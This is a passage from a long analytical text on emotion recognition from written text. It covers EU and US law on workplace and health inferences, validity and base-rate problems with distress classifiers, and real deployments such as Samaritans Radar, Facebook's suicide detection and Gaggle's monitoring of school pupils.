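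The GDPR's exception for sensitive data that a person has made public covers a public tweet in which someone says she has depression. It probably does not cover a diagnosis she never mentioned, such as depression that a classifier infers from her public tweet "Awake at 4 again. Kettle's on." In *Schrems v Meta* (2024, C-446/21), the EU Court of Justice took a similarly strict view when it held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event didn't entitle Facebook to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to personalise advertising.

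The exception lifts only the extra prohibition in Article 9. A company that analyses public posts still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must follow the GDPR's other principles, including purpose limitation and accuracy.

### Scores that drive decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but these require safeguards, and the limits are tighter for special categories of data.

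In *SCHUFA* (2023, C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The ruling rejected the argument, previously available to companies that sell scores, that their customers made the decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The case involved a woman who asked the agency about her score after a lender refused her a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

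The same reasoning would apply to the company that sold Ana's sadness score if the insurer relied heavily on it. If an underwriter gave the score little weight compared with Ana's medical history, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply. It would probably still apply if an employee simply approved whatever the software suggested.

### An employer that scores chat messages

Lena works for a software company in Germany. At 11:40 one night she writes to a colleague on the company's chat, "Fine. I'll redo it. Third night this week." The company runs all messages through a classifier, which gives this one an anger score of 0.74. Her manager receives her average score every week and uses it in her appraisal. The table shows how the rules apply to this system and three variations on it:

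| What the software does | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Scores her words for anger and tells her manager | outside the ban; high-risk rules from December 2027 | personal data, so the company needs a legal basis |
| Does the same, but also uses her typing rhythm | banned since February 2025 | personal data, with no lawful purpose |
| Scores her words for burnout and tells her manager | outside the ban; high-risk rules from December 2027 | health data, so the company also needs an Article 9 exception |
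| Warns only Lena that a message may sound angry | outside the ban; probably not high-risk | personal data, but much easier to justify |

The European Commission's draft guidelines classify the first and third versions as high-risk because they monitor behaviour, which includes how people interact with colleagues. They remain high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision. Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as these versions do. The draft excludes tools like the fourth version, which support workers in their tasks and report potential problems only to them.

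Under the GDPR, the company can't easily rely on Lena's consent, because she may be afraid to refuse. It could claim a legitimate interest in a pleasant working atmosphere, but would have to show that scoring everyone's messages is necessary and doesn't unduly harm their writers. This is difficult to show because the emotion a reader or model assigns to a post often differs from the one the writer reports. Lena may have been tired or joking with a friend. Explicit consent has the same weakness in the burnout version, and an occupational doctor would have a much better case for processing the data than her manager.

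If the company refuses to renew Lena's contract mainly because of her score, Article 22 also becomes relevant. Her employer can't rely on the exception for public data, because chat between colleagues isn't public. The AI Act also lets member states give workers stronger protection. In Germany, an elected works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that monitors behaviour or performance.

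### The United States

Protection in the United States depends heavily on the state and the kind of data. The best-known state law on biometrics, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, covers face geometry and voiceprints but expressly excludes "writing samples". As in the EU, an employer can avoid the biometric rules by analysing text instead of faces or voices.

Some privacy laws apply to inferences from text. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including "psychological trends". Californians, including employees of the businesses it covers, can ask to see these inferences, but the law doesn't forbid making them. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including with machine learning. It would probably protect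 a customer whom an app labelled depressed, but it excludes people acting as employees. The federal Americans with Disabilities Act restricts when employers may ask whether an employee has a disability. It was written long before such software existed, so it isn't clear whether scanning messages for depression counts as asking.

Some states have given companies a reason to look for distress in users. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies that run AI companions to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for responding, including by referring them to crisis services. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, similarly requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report how many referrals they made in the previous year, without identifying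 anyone, and to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

Both laws concern what users express, so a company could comply without inferring anybody's general mood. But people don't always state such thoughts directly. Companies have a reason to detect distress broadly, because missing a veiled remark may lead to a lawsuit, whereas showing someone a helpline number they didn't need only annoys them. This detection creates highly sensitive records. In the EU, they would almost certainly be health data, and a company would need an exception under Article 9 before creating them.

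A 2025 Illinois law allows licensed therapists to use AI for some supporting tasks but bars them from using it to detect clients' emotions or mental states. Unlike the EU's ban, the Illinois ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover text.

### The case for treating text like faces and voices

The AI Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that emotional expression varies between cultures and situations, that the systems are unreliable and may discriminate, and that workers and students have little power to object. These reasons also apply to text. Classifiers overdetect anger in African American Vernacular English and perform poorly in many languages, and employees can't refuse to write to their colleagues any more than they can refuse to speak in meetings. Limiting the ban to biometrics also encourages employers to switch to text, for example by buying software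 that looks for burnout in emails instead of voices.

People choose their words, while a face or voice can reveal a feeling they are trying to hide, which is some reason to treat text differently. However, chat systems usually keep what people write, whereas a facial expression is gone in a second unless somebody records it. An employer could therefore score five years of old messages in an afternoon, with a classifier that didn't exist when people wrote them.

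A more serious objection is that a ban on inferring emotions from text could also cover tools that benefit workers. A filter that hides abusive messages has to detect hostility, and a chatbot that answers a frustrated employee politely has to detect the frustration. Voice and face analysis is easier to separate from ordinary office software, so a ban on it blocks fewer useful tools.

That objection applies to a ban on all emotion inference from text at work, but not to a narrower one. Lawmakers could forbid employers and schools from scoring the emotions of individual workers or students, whatever data they use, and still allow tools that only filter messages or advise the writer. The draft guidelines already make a similar distinction between software that reports to the employer and software that reports only to the worker.

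The GDPR and the high-risk rules may be enough to deal with the worst cases, such as a secret burnout score. But the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, and they will regulate the scoring of workers' messages, not stop it. Under the GDPR, much depends on whether a regulator or court considers a particular score necessary, and a worker who doesn't know about the score is unlikely to complain. The reasons given for the biometric ban seem just as strong when the software analyzes only text, if an employer can use the scores against a named worker.

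## Why an accurate classifier may be unfit for a decision

When readers label the test messages, a classifier's accuracy measures how often it agrees with those readers, and it would be just as high if the writers had all felt something else. Lena's employer, which scores its staff's chat messages for anger, might defend itself by saying that its classifier is 95% accurate, but if that figure came from such a test, it would not show that the classifier detects what staff feel.

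### What the score has to capture

Anger is what social scientists call a construct, something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from software arise because developers treat a construct and their way of measuring it as the same thing. One of their examples is software that chose US patients for extra care by predicting how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on their care than on that of white patients with similar needs, and the software tended to pass them over.

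Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Here is how each might apply to an anger score for chat messages:

| Aspect | Question | Example for an anger score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Insults should score higher than meeting invitations |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A score based on swearing misses icy politeness |
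| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | Compare it with what writers say they felt |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | It shouldn't rise because of the writer's dialect |
| Predictive validity | Does it go with other things it should go with? | Angrier weeks should bring more reported conflicts |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers know about the construct? | Scores should rise after unfair treatment |
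| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Staff may stop raising problems in writing |

A test on labelled messages covers very little of this table. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security, so such a test may not establish convergent validity. Two classifiers trained on readers' labels may agree only because they learned the same mistakes. Validity is also a matter of degree, so a measure can be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

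Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*. For 14 days, 19 people told a support app about events in their lives and rated their own feelings, and the researchers compared these ratings with the app's estimates. They had chosen the app's prompts by testing them on Claude Opus 4.8, a far newer model than those in most studies of emotion recognition. Over 1,093 sessions, the estimates matched people's ratings of pleasantness and control more closely than their ratings of arousal (how worked up they felt). An employer trying to detect anger needs accurate estimates of arousal, because arousal helps to distinguish anger from sadness. The researchers also found that whether users felt understood had little to do with how accurate the estimates were, so user satisfaction isn't evidence that the estimates are valid.

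### From a feeling to a judgement about a person

Even a perfect measure of anger wouldn't show whether Lena is good at her job. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the anger score correlates at 0.5 with how angry employees feel, and that felt anger correlates at −0.2 with job performance. If the score is related to performance only through anger, and the relationships are linear, its correlation with performance is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1. The score then accounts for (−0.1)² = 1% of the variation in performance. Each further step, such as from performance this year to performance next year, would weaken the link.

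Job performance is hard to measure. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of hiring software use substitutes such as a salesperson's number of sales, whether a flight attendant stays for a year, or a tutor's ratings from clients. None of these measures whether someone helps their colleagues. Mohammad similarly argues that even if software could accurately test someone's personality, there is little or no evidence that using it to choose staff would help.

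Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that such systems share seven flaws that better engineering can't easily remove. Labelling a message "angry" doesn't fall under this definition, but using the label to predict who will resign, commit violence or attempt suicide does.

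An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A classifier might correctly identify three employees as distressed when one is grieving, one has too much work and one has a bullying manager. A meeting with the manager could help the second and make things worse for the third. Decisions about people are rarely like deciding whether to take an umbrella, a comparison that defenders of prediction sometimes make. A forecast is enough for that decision because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and everyone knows what it is for.

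### When very few people are in distress

Suppose that 0.1% of a social network's million users are in severe distress, and the network wants to find them. Its classifier has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of the people in distress. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it correctly leaves 95% of the other users unflagged, so its false positive rate is 5%.

| | In severe distress | Not in severe distress | Total |
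|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags (1.8%) are correct. The classifier is 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common severe distress is among the people scored. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

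sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The same classifier gives very different results in different populations:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 95% |

A developer who tests the classifier on a dataset where half the posts come from people in distress will find that 95% of its flags are right. The developer could report this honestly, and the network could still find that 98% of the classifier's flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

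A base rate of 0.1% is realistic. In 2025, The Decoder reported OpenAI's rough estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. A classifier with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 40 million users every week.

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies, most of which used health records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms had a specificity of 93–95%, but they identified fewer than half of those who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. Of the patients they flagged, 6–17% had one of these outcomes. Studies that compared known self-harm cases with selected controls found a sensitivity of 82%, but Spittal and colleagues point out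 that this design overestimates accuracy. They conclude that the algorithms aren't accurate enough to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic. They found five models that predicted well on new data, though researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models in the review on data from outside the original study. They also cite experts who argue that services with limited places have to assess risk somehow, and that the alternative is a clinician's unaided judgement. Both reviews are mainly about patients whose records include diagnoses and earlier treatment, while an emotion classifier that sees a few posts has much less information.

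### Three flags in five posts

A company might review a person only after several flags, to avoid acting on a single mistake. This reduces false alarms, but it can widen the gap between groups.

Suppose that someone writes five posts, none of them angry, and that three anger flags trigger a review. If f is the false positive rate and each error is independent of the others, the probability of a review is:

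10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five false flags. In the Los Angeles study, SpanEmo's false positive rate was 25% for General American English and 60% for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and GPT-4o-mini's were roughly 6% and 18%. With those rates, the rule gives:

| | General American English | AAVE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
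| SpanEmo, one post wrongly flagged | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| SpanEmo, writer reviewed | 10% | 68% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one post wrongly flagged | 6% | 18% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, writer reviewed | 0.2% | 4.4% | 22 |

The better classifier sends far fewer people to review, but the ratio between the two groups' review rates is much larger. When errors are rare and a review requires three of them, that ratio is roughly the cube of the ratio between the groups' error rates.

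Real errors aren't independent, because a classifier that mistakes someone's favourite expression for anger will do so every time they use it. If all of a writer's posts got the same label, SpanEmo's labels would send 25% of one group and 60% of the other to review, a smaller gap than with independent errors. But the same people would get false alarms repeatedly, so requiring more flags before a review wouldn't protect them.

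The rule also needs a time limit. If errors are independent, SpanEmo's 25% error rate gives a General American writer a 10% chance of at least three false flags in five posts, and a 91% chance in 20 posts. An employer that counted flags over a year would review nearly everyone who writes a lot.

Adjusting the classifier so that its flags are equally reliable for both groups wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that 10% of one group's posts and 30% of another's are angry, and that in both groups the classifier finds 80% of the angry posts and 60% of its flags are correct. Per 1,000 posts, it wrongly flags 53 of the first group's 900 calm posts (6%) and 160 of the second group's 700 (23%). Wang and colleagues describe it as mathematically impossible for an imperfect system to make its scores mean the same for both groups and also give them equal false positive rates when their base rates differ.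 Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between these goals is a decision about values, which developers often present as a technical matter.

### What each mistake costs

Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors may do much more harm than others. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is really in distress, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they aren't. Acting does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently, if p > C / (B + C).

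Suppose privately showing someone a helpline number does 200 times as much good when they need it as harm when they don't. The network should show it to anyone whose probability of needing it is above 1/201, or 0.5%, so a flag that is right 1.8% of the time is reliable enough. If sending the police does only four times as much good when needed as harm when not, the probability has to be above 20%, and the same flag is far too unreliable. Unnecessary visits can be very harmful. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people with untreated mental illness are 16 times more likely than others to be killed in encounters with the police.

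These ratios are invented, and in practice people disagree about what they should be. Wang and colleagues found no consensus for most applications on how to weigh false positives against false negatives. Mohammad asks whether automatic systems should be used at all in health when nobody can put a value on the harm an error causes. A company that sets a threshold, or just accepts the default, still chooses how to weigh these errors, and the people harmed by them usually have no say.

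### When conditions change after the test

A classifier can do well on a good test and then perform worse in use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. An independent study of the tool in use found an AUC of 0.63.

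One reason an accurate classifier may be unfit for a decision is that the people it scores differ from the people in its training data. Slang changes, and office writing may be very different from the Reddit comments a classifier was trained on. The base rate can also differ. Wang and colleagues describe a risk score for US defendants that courts used in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data. Its thresholds were much too low for those places, so courts detained too many people.

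Training data can also hide the effect of help that people already get. One hospital algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, but they did well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. An emotion classifier could make the same mistake if friends respond quickly to openly desperate posts. The people who write them may then come to less harm, and software trained on those outcomes could learn that open desperation is a sign of safety.

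People also change how they write when a score has consequences for them. Employees may feign cheerfulness in messages they know will be scored, just as job applicants who expect software to screen their CVs fill them with keywords from the advertisement. This favours people who know how the system works.

### Contesting a feeling

Some decisions will be wrong, so people need a way to challenge them. Wang and colleagues say this requires an explanation of the decision, access to the data behind it, and someone who can review and correct it. This takes time, which reduces the savings from automation. If a tenth of the 49,950 people wrongly flagged in the example appealed, and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would take about 2,500 hours.

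Emotion labels are unusually hard to challenge. Someone refused a loan because of a debt they have already repaid can show a receipt, but Lena has no similar proof that she wasn't angry at 11:40 at night. If her employer accepts her denial, anyone can cancel a flag the same way, but if it trusts the score instead, she has no real way to appeal. The employer can avoid this problem only by basing the decision on something both sides can check, such as whether she insulted a colleague, which it could have looked for without inferring her emotions.

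### Harm from correct labels

Suppose an employer's classifier correctly identifies the ten angriest people in the company. They are angry because of unpaid overtime, and the employer decides not to renew their contracts. The classifier made no mistakes about these ten people, and a more accurate one would only have helped the employer find more angry employees.

Mohammad's examples of inappropriate uses include finding a government's opponents in order to persecute them, and aiming advertisements at people when they are emotionally vulnerable. Mohammad's objection to basing insurance premiums on people's posts also holds whether or not the inference is accurate. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, these are failures of consequential validity. They argue that we shouldn't use a measurement in a setting where using it means giving up values we want to keep.

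### People misread emotions too

Managers, teachers and doctors already judge how people feel, often badly. In the study by Li and colleagues, language models matched writers' own labels better than human readers did. It seems unfair to reject software for making mistakes that people make more often.

This argument is good when somebody has to guess an emotion from text anyway. A crisis line with 200 unread messages must choose which to answer first, and a classifier that ranks them better than a tired volunteer could save lives. Even there, the average may not be the right comparison, because Li and colleagues found that in-group annotators recognised grief and sadness as well as the models did, or better.

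In many other cases, nobody needs to guess what a person feels. An insurer can set premiums without knowing its customers' moods, and a manager who wonders whether Lena is angry can ask her. The manager can also base Lena's appraisal on her work instead of an anger score, so that it doesn't depend on reading her emotions correctly.

Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. Li and colleagues found that the models generally agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants for seeming hostile. If their managers make independent errors, the chance that all three reject a suitable applicant is 0.8%. If all three use the same classifier on the same application letter, the chance is 20%.

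### Having a person check the flags

Many companies say that software only flags people and that a human makes the decision. In the social network example, reviewers would have 50,850 flags to read, which would take over 4,200 hours at five minutes each. Only about one flag in 57 would be right, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be correct 98% of the time.

Suppose the reviewers are conscientious and confirm 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. They would confirm 720 people in distress and 4,995 others, so 13% of the confirmed flags would be right. That is about seven times the percentage for the software alone, but it still means contacting about seven people by mistake for each one in distress. The reviewers would also dismiss 180 people who needed help, and would never see the 100 whom the software missed.

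Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the software. A reviewer who doesn't know the writer's dialect may take the same joke for a threat. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that people tend to trust an algorithm's predictions over human judgement, so a reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 may look for reasons to agree with it.

Review helps most when the reviewer has new information. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation, so reading the whole conversation may clarify a case that is unclear from one message. Talking to the person may help even more. Spittal and colleagues recommend giving every hospital patient who has self-harmed a needs assessment and good aftercare, instead of using a score to decide who gets them.

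### Using only totals

A safer option is to use emotion recognition only for totals, such as the share of posts that express sadness each week. No individual faces a decision because of one mislabelled post, and researchers can correct the total for known errors. If m is the share of posts that the classifier marks, the true share is:

b = (m − f) / (s − f)

This works well for common emotions. Suppose 30% of posts are sad and the classifier has the same 90% sensitivity as before. Researchers think its false positive rate is 5%, but it is 5.1%. The classifier will mark 30.6% of the posts as sad, and the formula will give an almost correct estimate of 30.1%.

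The same small mistake is serious when estimating something rare. If 0.1% of users are in severe distress, the classifier will mark 5.18% of them all, and the formula will give an estimate of 0.22%, more than twice the true figure. A new slang phrase that raised the false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point could look like a doubling of severe distress.

Totals can also fail to reflect what people feel. The pilot trial *GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared a mindfulness chatbot with a general one. The sentiment of what people wrote improved more with the mindfulness chatbot, but their own mood ratings showed no significant difference between the groups. Measuring only the text would have missed this discrepancy. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference in mood, or the chatbot may have changed how people wrote more than how they felt.

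Whether aggregate results are safe also depends on who receives them. A country's average mood identifies nobody, but a manager who sees the average for a team of four can infer a lot about its members, especially when three are on holiday and the average reflects only one person. Even a city-wide map can lead to decisions about particular neighbourhoods. Aggregate results are most defensible for common emotions in large groups, when researchers have recently checked the error rates and have other evidence.

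### Evidence for one decision

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that a system is justified, rather than critics having to show that it is harmful, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) use ideas about validity to develop similar questions about whether a predictive tool should exist at all. The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Wang and colleagues see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday and sending them advertisements. They expect much more evidence when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, or when the decision imposes a burden.

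The evidence also has to concern a particular decision. Suppose that the social network wants to decide which users should get a private message from a trained counsellor. It would need:

1. **A definition of severe distress that doesn't depend on the classifier.** A clinician could interview users within a day or two of their posts. The researchers behind *Beyond Her* (2026) used questionnaires and repeated mood reports to study users of AI companions, because emotional states are "only weakly expressed in text".
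2. **Error rates among its own users, at the threshold it plans to use.** These should include the share of flags that are right and separate results for each dialect, language and group, with enough people in each to detect a difference.
3. **An estimate of how many people it misses.** This is difficult, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only about one person in severe distress. The network would have to interview more of the users who scored just below the threshold and adjust for this in its calculations.
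4. **A record of what happens to people flagged by mistake.** Some may find the message kind or slightly odd, while others may stop posting about their problems.
5. **A way for users to find out about the scoring, refuse it and have their scores deleted.** The network should also show that scores don't reach anyone except the counsellors.
6. **A date for repeating the tests.** It should repeat them sooner if the model or the user population changes, and decide in advance which results would make it stop.
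7. **A trial of the message itself.** The network could randomly assign half of the flagged users to receive a counsellor's message and the other half to see a helpline number, then compare how many get help and how they feel a month later.

The trial matters most, because the other evidence could be favourable even if the message helped nobody. It should also include a third group, chosen at random from all users, who see the helpline number whether or not the classifier flags them. If people in distress in that group do just as well, the network can show the number to everyone and stop scoring their posts.

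## What happened when such systems were used on people

Samaritans, Meta, Gaggle and OpenAI have all used software to look for distress in people's writing, and none of them seems to have published a trial of that kind. Most of these systems look for certain phrases, or for signs that someone may harm themselves or others, rather than labeling emotions, so the error rates for anger and sadness labels don't directly apply to them. US border officials have bought software that does label emotions.

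| | Whose writing | What the software looks for | Who receives a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Twitter users whom a subscriber followed | phrases on a list | the subscriber |
| Facebook's suicide detection | Facebook users | suicidal thoughts | Facebook's reviewers, sometimes emergency services |
| Gaggle | pupils using school accounts or devices | self-harm, violence, bullying | Gaggle's reviewers, then the school |
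| Aware | employees using workplace chat | sentiment, toxicity | the employer, mainly as trends |
| Fivecast ONYX | people of interest to border officials | sentiment and emotions, such as anger | officials |
| ChatGPT | its users | acute distress | another model, which answers instead |
| Meta AI | teenagers whose parents supervise their accounts | suicide or self-harm | Meta's reviewers, then the parents |

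### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in emotional distress, launched Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up to have it check the public tweets of the accounts they followed. It looked for phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber links to the tweet and to guidance on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet from a friend.

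Samaritans didn't tell people that Radar was checking their tweets, or ask for their consent. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, as ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported, but only if they had heard of Radar. Critics pointed out that a bully could subscribe as easily as a friend. People with mental health problems were using Twitter to support each other, often in the same phrases that Radar looked for, and some warned that Radar would drive them off Twitter. Samaritans suspended the service after nine days, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

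In December 2014, while Radar was suspended, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sent Samaritans its conclusions in a letter, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reprints in full. The charity had spent a year developing Radar with academic linguists and had tested it on many people, most of whom had some connection to the project. The ICO cited media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every real one. The letter doesn't explain how the 4% was calculated, so the figure is only a rough guide.

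Samaritans had argued on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The ICO disagreed, partly because someone who might have scrolled past "help me" in a tweet about homework will take it more seriously when a suicide prevention charity emails it to them. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with data protection law, although it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered harm. Samaritans' own account doesn't mention anyone whom an alert helped, but Radar ran for only nine days, which left little time to find out.

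### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook also began with a list of phrases, but found that matching them couldn't distinguish despair from exaggeration. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) gives the example of someone with so much homework that they "just wanna kill myself". So the company trained a classifier on posts that friends and family had reported, using its reviewers' decisions as labels. The labels were therefore third-party judgments about suicidal thoughts rather than emotions.

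One model scored the words of a post and another scored the comments on it. A third combined their scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. If the result was high enough, the post went to a trained reviewer. The comments helped because the writer's friends often know things that the post leaves out. Facebook found that "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under posts by people in imminent danger, while "I'm here for you" was more typical of less urgent posts.

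Facebook's classifier probably works less well for isolated people. It has less evidence when nobody comments on a post, and it learned largely from posts that the writers' friends had reported. Facebook also had less training data in some languages, and used models that could transfer what they had learned from other languages. In 2021, it warned that its description of the system might be out of date.

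If the reviewer thought someone was at risk, Facebook showed that person sources of support the next time they opened the site. In urgent cases, staff contacted local emergency services. In the first year, the software led to 3,500 reports to emergency services, or about ten a day, according to WHYY's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. That figure excludes cases that users reported. Facebook hadn't deployed the system in Europe.

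Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 3,500 were real emergencies. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal researcher, criticised Facebook for refusing to share its accuracy rate. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, replied that revealing too much about how the system worked could help people game it. That is a reason to keep the phrases and thresholds secret, but it's hard to see how anyone could exploit the number of visits that found a person in danger.

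The number of referrals has grown since then. Meta, Facebook's parent company, made more than 19,000 worldwide in 2025, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the earlier one because it isn't limited to posts that software found. In *Suicide prevention*, Meta credits these welfare checks with saving lives. That is very plausible with so many referrals, but the page doesn't give the number of people responders reached in time or the number of unnecessary visits, and it doesn't mention a way to opt out of the scanning. Meta doesn't seem to have published error rates by language, dialect or race.

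### Pupils' writing

American schools monitor much more than public posts. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools used software to monitor students online. One supplier, Gaggle, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to The Hechinger Report. Its software runs at all hours, scanning what students write and search for on school devices and on personal devices logged in to a school account. If it detects a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's staff, who decide whether to alert the school. If nobody at the school answers in an emergency, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

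Companies that sell this software don't publish how often it raises false alarms, so the best evidence comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported that Gaggle, one of these companies, sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 about homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

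That still leaves over 400 alerts that officials took seriously. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. One useful alert in three would be a high proportion if the alerts covered only something as rare as a suicidal crisis, but they covered many other problems too, and Gaggle's staff had already had a chance to filter out mistakes. The figure also doesn't show how many at-risk students the software missed. Time published an essay by researchers who found no studies of these missed cases, and no records of what schools and police did after alerts or what became of the students.

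The harm a false alarm does depends on how adults respond. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the chat, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have used the incident to teach her instead.

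Monitoring software can even react to words that the writer has deleted. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes an Arizona student who was drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. Less than an hour later, the principal phoned her, and the school suspended him although he had never been in trouble. His family has sued. A classifier that reads drafts lacks even the weak evidence that the writer chose to express something, because the writer may still delete the text.

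Alerts about mental health can have severe consequences too. Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those hospitalisations may have prevented a death, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. Nobody can tell whether the alerts did the students more good than harm without knowing what happened to them afterwards.

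In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's students were the subject of a Gaggle alert within a year, and at one arts school about a quarter had written something that triggered one. One counsellor there considered the software good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Many families hadn't known anything was wrong. But the counsellor said students find ways around the software once they realise it is flagging them.

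The district then accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that Gaggle had saved, including poems, diary entries and conversations with chatbots. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school staff. The software could have harmed these students even if it was right that they were distressed. LGBTQ+ teenagers are more likely than others to be depressed and to look for support online, so they probably face this risk more often.

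According to an advocate in Durham, North Carolina, one student's unsupportive family found out that the student was LGBTQ+ because Gaggle had sent an alert about self-harm. Most staff had found Gaggle helpful, but the school board stopped using it in 2023. In Oklahoma, a student named Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The district had refused her father's request to let her use her own computer.

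A former superintendent told reporters that one student in the Seattle area, who may have been a victim of trafficking, used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that they would read the messages. The student benefited from the surveillance by asking for help, not because software inferred a hidden feeling. No independent research shows that monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or violence. Vancouver's latest three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor.

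Nine current and former students in Lawrence sued the school district in August 2025, arguing that searching their files without suspicion violates their constitutional rights to free expression and to freedom from unreasonable searches. Several were journalists on school publications. Administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from the monitoring, but the students say this never happened.

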